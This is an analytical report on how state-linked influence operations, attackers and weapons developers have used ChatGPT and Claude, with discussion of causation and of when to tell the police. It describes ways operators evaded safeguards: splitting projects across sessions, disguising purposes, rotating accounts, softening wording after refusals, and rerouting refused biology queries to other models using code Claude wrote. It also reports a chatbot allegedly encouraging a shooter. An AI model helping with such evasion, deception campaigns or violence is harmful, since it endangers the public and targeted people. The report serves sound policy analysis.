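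In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report describing a similar campaign as already under way.

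OpenAI then looked for the campaign online. Investigators found a hashtag from the status report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, often on newly created accounts. The phrase is so rare that it is unlikely to have appeared in the right weeks by chance, which is good evidence that the campaign went ahead. The posts did not appear to have been generated by OpenAI's models.

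The operation's posts reached almost nobody. The most viewed YouTube video that OpenAI checked had four views, and the most viewed image on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity, since the user wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user also had ChatGPT edit reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", which had 300 operators in one province and thousands of fake accounts. According to one update, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments.

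These figures come from an official's reports on their own programme. Staff have reason to exaggerate their work to superiors, and OpenAI could verify only some of the claims. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter published with the report, argues that the size of the institution matters more here than likes and shares. This makes sense for harassment, which doesn't need a large audience. The user described flooding X with false complaints about a dissident, Hui Bo, and creating accounts that imitated his. OpenAI found that X had restricted his real account and that searches for his name returned the imitations, but it couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

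### Comments on data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that OpenAI believed were probably from China. The first group posed as ordinary Americans and posted comments and images on X claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

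The operators used ChatGPT to write the comments, edit images and polish work reports about keeping social media accounts active. They also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li.

The second group wrote comments and cartoons criticising US tariffs and technology policy. The operators wanted President Trump in the cartoons but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user asked for a system to monitor public opinion and "key persons" online, and ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but not on collecting it for surveillance. The requests used terms common in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

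OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest on the scale, and found little or no engagement with most of the posts.

OpenAI has more at stake here than in most cases because it needs data centres and was itself a target. X accounts that it connected to the second group falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the operators exploited existing public concerns, and they attached their comments to genuine news stories about electricity prices. Evidence that foreign accounts repeated a complaint doesn't show that the complaint is false or that its other supporters are insincere.

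### The International Burke Institute

In August OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts very likely based in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write short posts for five platforms, and told it to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian. They also used it to write replies to real Substack users, design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise the channels' activity in Russian. OpenAI does not mention ChatGPT refusing any requests.

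ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 that the site attributed to named experts and found that 34 had been copied from work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science.

The Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but individual posts got few views. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

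Outsiders could check more of this case than of most others. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers listed by the institute denied being affiliated with it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that UNICEF denied being a partner and that the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

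These checks support the claim that the institute misrepresented itself, but they don't show who controls it. A few real people in Israel may have represented it at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

### Anthropic's nine cases

The influence section of Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider range of operators, including advertising firms, state media staff and an opposition movement in exile.

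| Main target | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | What Claude did | Reported refusals | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian speaker linked to Politology, a Russian influence organisation | Radio scripts, staff contracts, forged documents | Naming real people as militants | 4 |
| Audiences on six continents | A French advertising agency, clients unknown | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | None | 2 |
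| Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | Voter targeting, software for about 1,000 fake accounts | Parts of a defamatory dossier | 2 |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and global audiences | People supplying Russian state media (high confidence) | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | None | Not rated |
| Iran and foreign audiences | Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in six languages | None | 3 |
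| Rural Bangladesh | One person, no proof of party involvement | Invented news stories in batches | None | 3 |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to the exiled opposition group MEK, central control unproven | Conversations in a real activist's name, profiles, posts | None | 2 |
| Kenya | One person, identity unknown | Tweets in batches of 50 | None | 1 |
| The Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators | A user linked to United Arab Emirates officials (high confidence) | Testimony for the UN, files on politicians, posts | None | 3 |

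Refusals usually changed what the operators asked for without stopping them. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The refusal may still have protected them, but the report doesn't say what happened to them, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The Malaysian platform's developers negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building. Someone working for Russian state media told Claude to drop its warnings that claims were unverified.

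Anthropic appears to apply the Breakout Scale inconsistently. It rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because videos matching the operation's output had appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. That pattern is Category Two under Nimmo's definition, and Anthropic gave the Malaysian operation that rating for the same pattern. Anthropic also based its rating of the Emirati operation mainly on the number of platforms.

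The MEK operation's Category Two rating on the Breakout Scale is a poor measure of its harm. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that an AI was involved. They also profiled people inside Iran by details such as age, occupation and arrest history, which could endanger those people even if no posts spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek wide exposure and misses those that work through relationships.

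### What the operators used models for

Most of these operators used models for office work, such as translating articles, writing comments, rewriting news with a new slant and preparing reports for their managers. The operator in the Central African Republic also had Claude score radio staff and recommend which to dismiss. Many of these requests look ordinary on their own, unlike the whole campaigns that Anthropic's models refused in simulated tests.

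This office work is very different from the long, paid conversations in the persuasion experiments. A social media user may spend two seconds on a comment. Only the MEK operation relied on sustained conversation, so the large effects in the experiments can't be used to estimate what the other operations achieved. The covert assistant in the eight-week study was closer to everyday use, and it had little effect.

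A batch of tweets in OpenAI's February report shows how much a tweet's reach can depend on the account that posts it. One user working for Rybar, a Russian media network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Two accounts are too few to establish a general rule, but the same model wrote both tweets in the same reply, so its ability is unlikely to explain the difference. Nimmo made a similar point two years earlier, when he told NPR that AI helps operators with volume and translation but not with reaching an audience, according to Michigan Public (2024).

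Models probably save labour. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages from a single Claude account, but nobody knows how many it would have published without AI. The earlier study of DC Weekly is better evidence because it compared the site's output before and after the switch to AI.

A high Breakout category also doesn't show that AI made an operation successful. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America built around a fake research centre. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports. OpenAI still rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

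*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators also used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts, and that some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But much of the research the centre published came from local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. An Iranian operation in the same report placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but its social media comments attracted little attention. Both operations succeeded mostly by deceiving editors and employees, which influence operators did long before chatbots existed.

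### Moving to other tools

A refusal or ban may only send an operator elsewhere, an effect researchers call displacement. The campaign against Takaichi is the clearest example because OpenAI saw the request, the refusal and the later report that the work had gone ahead. The user's reports also mention experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI learned of this only because the user came back to have the reports edited.

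Other operators open new accounts or use several companies' models. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI warned Anthropic about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after earlier misuse, and Anthropic then found the Kenyan operation. OpenAI has also linked the people behind A2Z, an operation it had banned, to an operation that Anthropic later disrupted. Politology, which Anthropic connected to the radio campaign in the Central African Republic, may also have been behind the fake research centre in Latin America. If both attributions are right, Politology used both Claude and ChatGPT, though perhaps at the same time.

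Bans may still hinder these operations, since replacing accounts takes time and the next model may be worse or more expensive. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report used VPNs to reach an American model even though capable Chinese ones were available, which suggests that they saw some advantage in it, though OpenAI doesn't know what. To measure how much a ban hinders an operation, investigators would have to compare its output before and after, but they usually lose sight of the operators once they ban them.

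### Choosing which cases to publish

Companies choose which operations to write about, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the total number of cases it chose from. Readers therefore can't tell from these reports what share of operations use AI or what share the companies catch. They also can't tell how often models refuse, because the reports describe a handful of refusals but don't give the number of requests the models granted.

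The reported cases also depend on what investigators look for. Anthropic lists operations from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, but not the United States. American campaigns may misuse Claude less, or investigators may be less likely to suspect a marketing firm in Ohio than a user who hides a connection from Tehran.

Most of the detected operations reached few people, but this is weak evidence about the ones that escaped detection. As an invented example, suppose 100 operations are running, of which 80 are clumsy and reach nobody, and 20 are careful and find an audience. If companies catch half of the clumsy ones and a tenth of the careful ones, they catch 42. Only two of those 42 (5%) had an audience, compared with 20% of all the operations.

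Early detection also lowers an operation's measured reach. Anthropic says it disrupted the French agency's network before the network could build an audience. The low engagement may mean that fake news sites don't attract readers, or that these sites had too little time to find any.

For the same reasons, the ratings can't establish a trend. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, in May 2024, scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. The Category Five case came more than two years later. Operators may have become more effective, or OpenAI may have become better at finding effective operations. It would help if the companies published a rating for every operation they ban in a given period, including those they don't find interesting enough for a report.

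## Reports of people who used chatbots to plan violence or build weapons

Investigators of influence operations know what the operators typed but rarely what it achieved. When someone uses a chatbot to plan violence, the outcome is usually clear, but the chatbot's contribution is hard to determine. Most of the evidence in these cases comes from police, prosecutors and people suing AI companies, who tend to release selected parts of a conversation.

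By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism had counted more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, extremist violence or mass violence, and had linked them to more than 70 deaths. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the counter-terrorism research centre ICCT, uses a narrower count and finds at least eleven extremist plots involving AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It also cites Cambridge University interviews with militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they use chatbots "a lot". Their answers suggest that counts based on public cases miss a good deal of use, though the militants may have been boasting.

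### The Las Vegas explosion

On January 1, 2025, a US Army soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. The blast injured seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look into how much explosive he needed, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). Fortune (2025) reports that he also asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

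Police released the questions Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT. For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put the same 22 questions to ChatGPT, which answered 21 in depth and refused one. The test took less than eight minutes. It doesn't show what ChatGPT told Livelsberger, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and OpenAI may have changed it after the attack. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

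Experts interviewed by the Las Vegas Review-Journal disagreed about how much the chatbot's answers to Livelsberger mattered. Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, saw nothing in them that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the model should clearly have refused some of his requests. Both can be right, because a model's safeguards can fail even when its answers add nothing to what is available elsewhere.

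Tom's Hardware reports that, according to police findings, some of ChatGPT's answers were crucial to planning the explosion. Those answers may still have been easy to find elsewhere. If each question had taken five minutes with a search engine, ChatGPT would have saved Livelsberger less than two hours. He was also an experienced special forces soldier. When police briefed reporters, investigators had not yet established what set off the explosion, so it was unclear whether any of the answers had contributed to it.

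### The shootings in Canada and Florida

The person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI did not contact the local police even though its safety team had recommended doing so, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*. The provincial government sued OpenAI in California in September. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes the province's claim that one call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy".

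The replies ChatGPT allegedly gave the Tumbler Ridge shooter differ from those in the Las Vegas case. British Columbia's attorney general said she was shocked by an article reporting that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a gun in a classroom (paNOW, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot wrote violent stories for the shooter (Global News, *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*, 2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as writing "You can still be twisted" and "Just be clever about it."

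If these quotations are accurate and mean what they appear to mean, OpenAI can't answer them by saying the information was public, as it did in the Las Vegas case, because a web page doesn't respond to a particular person's ideas or approve of them. But a line about being "twisted" could refer to a character in a story, and lawyers choose the most damaging passages. iNFOnews.ca's *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (2026) reports that court filings have revealed further details of the conversations. We would need the full logs to know how often ChatGPT refused or tried to discourage the shooter, and even then we might not be able to tell whether its replies changed the shooter's mind.

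Less is public about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In August 2026, a survivor filed a federal lawsuit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). ABC News reports that authorities say gunmen in both Florida and Canada used AI in their planning. This supports the claim that the gunmen used AI, but no court has yet ruled on whether it helped them.

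In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). A halt would not change how existing models respond. Uthmeier also wants criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (WFSU News, 2026). Such a law would have to specify whether an ordinary answer to an ordinary question, like most of those in Las Vegas, counts as aid.

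### The New Delhi car bomb

On November 10, 2025, a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed the driver and 11 other people and injured 29, according to The Week (2026). India's National Investigation Agency charged ten people in May 2026. Its charge sheet describes one of them, Jasir Bilal Wani, as the "in-house engineer" of a group linked to Al-Qaeda.

Telangana Today's *Delhi Red Fort blast* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the charge sheet's allegations about AI. Wani allegedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to build a rocket, and the group then tested rocket devices in a forest in Kashmir. The New Delhi attack used a car bomb, and Wani allegedly built its trigger from parts he had ordered online nearly two years earlier. Outlook India's *Red Fort Blast Probe* (2026) describes the alleged research more broadly, as covering explosives and drones, so ChatGPT may also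 have contributed to the car bomb, but the only query quoted from the charge sheet concerns rockets.

Other accounts of the Delhi Red Fort blast go further. OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the misuse of AI "directly contributed" to the explosion. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the group used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. If Tech Against Terrorism's count of more than 70 deaths includes all 11 victims of the blast, up to about a sixth of those deaths come from an attack in which the chatbot's role is uncertain.

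The investigators call the case an example of the "democratisation of terror technology", according to The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026). They allege that Wani followed both online tutorials and AI replies as he experimented. The driver, a doctor named Umer un Nabi, had also allegedly researched rockets and given him guidance. It is hard to tell which of these three sources of advice mattered. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI probably doesn't explain the timing of the blast, since The Week reports that the group had not fixed a date and that Nabi allegedly panicked after the police arrested several associates.

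### Military engineers who used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes six cases involving conventional weapons, a kind of misuse its earlier reports had not covered. Most of the people in these cases were specialists rather than novices.

| Where | Project | What Claude did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | A guided rocket and two missile programmes | Wrote guidance software | A test firing that apparently failed |
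| China | Defence against torpedoes | Drafted a specification and a proposal of over 200 pages | Documents and parts of the software |
| Russia | A swarm of attack drones | Wrote coordination and targeting software | Simulations, with some code on real circuit boards |
| China | Jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Built about 16 software modules | Twelve versions, later ones with targets in Taiwan |
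| Russia | Buying restricted goods for defence customers | Found middlemen and drafted emails that hid the buyer | At least one order described as shipped |
| China | Intelligence on microwave weapons | Researched suppliers and wrote briefings | Reports for senior officials |

The Yemeni group worked in the north of the country and wanted one of its missiles to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. According to Anthropic, it used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, one to write code, one to do research and one to check the code. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. Within hours of the failed test, it returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong.

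The group got a substantial amount of engineering work out of Claude before its weapon apparently failed. ABC News summarises this as an unsuccessful attempt to build missiles with Claude, but a failed test also gives engineers information for the next one. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude.

These cases suggest a different kind of uplift from the one people fear novices could get. Anthropic says the actors in the four development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so the model mainly saved them labour. That could matter a lot to a group with few programmers. Nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without Claude. The developer of the Chinese jamming software was also running another model on an internal network.

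The cases also show that a single request may reveal little. The Russian drone team had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. In the Russian purchasing case, each supplier search or request for a quote looked mundane. Anthropic has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, which should help more with explicit requests than with disguised ones.

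### Biologists whose intentions are unclear

The report's five biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries. All the work was *dual-use*, meaning that the same knowledge could help develop a treatment or a weapon.

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and better evade immunity. The application pointed to civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026).

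The request had come through a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform then began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse to answer. Claude wrote much of the code for this rerouting because the operator had described it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

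In a second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The classifiers plausibly worked, although this relies on Anthropic's own assessment of how little the models helped.

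The classifiers blocked little or nothing in the other three cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mainly for medical purposes, and one told it to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic says it designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge an expert's purpose. It concludes that only vetted users should get its most advanced biological capabilities.

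Writing a grant application in an hour would save most people time, but it doesn't necessarily speed up the laboratory work, and nothing suggests that any of these projects produced a weapon. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says the cases are not evidence that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent.

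### Why case reports rarely establish causation

Investigators can prove from a chat log that someone asked a model for help and got it. To prove that the model caused an attack, they would also have to know what the person would have done without it, which a chat log doesn't record.

Controlled trials can estimate how often AI makes the difference in general. With *p_AI* and *p_0* again standing for the success rates with and without AI, and assuming that AI never makes anyone fail, the share of successes with AI that would not have happened otherwise is

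*1 − p_0 / p_AI*.

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. Then a third of the people who succeed with AI would have failed without it. Their chat logs would look similar to those of the people who would have succeeded anyway. No trial has measured these rates for bombings or shootings, so nobody can apply the formula to the cases above.

Counting the attackers who used chatbots doesn't show whether chatbots contribute to violence. If half of all adults use chatbots and attackers use them at the same rate, about half of attackers will have a chatbot history even if chatbots have no effect on violence. Many will have asked about their plans, just as earlier attackers used search engines. The number of such cases will therefore grow as chatbots become more popular, whether or not they make attacks more likely.

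Case reports also leave out people whom a chatbot dissuaded from violence, because no attack followed and nobody investigated. If a model dissuaded ten people and encouraged one, the reports would include only the person it encouraged.

A causal claim is more convincing when there are signs that the attacker used the model's reply, such as a change of plan right after it or a device with the same unusual mistake the model made. The Yemeni group's return to Claude after its failed test ties the model closely to the rocket, but the group might still have reached the test without Claude. Encouragement is harder to trace because it can't be seen in the weapon itself.

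### When to tell the police

British Columbia's lawsuit raises the question of when a company should report a user who hasn't yet hurt anyone. The argument that reporting could prevent violence is strongest when staff have already read the conversation and found it alarming, as apparently happened before Tumbler Ridge. If the company only closes the account, a dangerous person may continue with another chatbot, and the company can no longer see what they do.

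A report can prevent an attack only if the police identify the user, find legal grounds to act, and then stop the attack. If the chances of these three steps were 90%, 50% and 50% (invented figures), a report about a real attacker would prevent the attack about 22% of the time. The lawsuit's claim that a call "could" have prevented the shooting is therefore easier to defend than a claim that it would have.

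Most people who write about violence to a chatbot never attack anyone. Suppose that in a year, reviewers find 10,000 users alarming, and ten of them later carry out attacks. The company reports 500 users, including four of the attackers, under a strict rule, and all 10,000 under a broad one. With the 22% success rate, the strict rule prevents about 0.9 attacks and the broad rule about 2.2, so each additional attack prevented takes roughly 7,000 more reports. This assumes that the police investigate 10,000 reports as carefully as 500.

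Privacy is another objection to the broad rule. Novelists write about murder, and people in distress sometimes describe violent thoughts to get help controlling them. If people expect to be reported to the police, some will stop confiding in anyone, and others will move to downloaded models that no company monitors. A company with users around the world would also have to decide which police forces to trust, since some governments treat peaceful opposition as terrorism.

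A duty to report would probably have made no difference in Las Vegas. Sheriff Kevin McMahill doubted that Livelsberger's questions could have raised any flags beforehand, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Tumbler Ridge is a better test of such a duty, but hindsight makes OpenAI's decision look easier than it was. Judging that decision fairly would require knowing how many other users its safety team had recommended reporting and how many of them turned out to be harmless.

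Chatbot providers have options between staying silent and calling the police. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study of chatbots and extremism by the think tank ISD, recommends both safety tests with longer, escalating conversations and ways to intervene beyond refusing requests and closing accounts. A provider could, for example, put a troubled user in touch with a crisis service. This would suit someone who is still undecided about violence, but it would be a poor response to someone who has a weapon and has set a date for an attack.

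OpenAI's published standard for notifying the police requires a credible and imminent risk to others. The imminence requirement limits false alarms but can exclude someone who is months away from acting. OpenAI's referral counts would be more useful if the company also published the number of users whom staff considered reporting but did not. The new state incident laws require companies to inform regulators about serious incidents, but not to warn the police about individual users.
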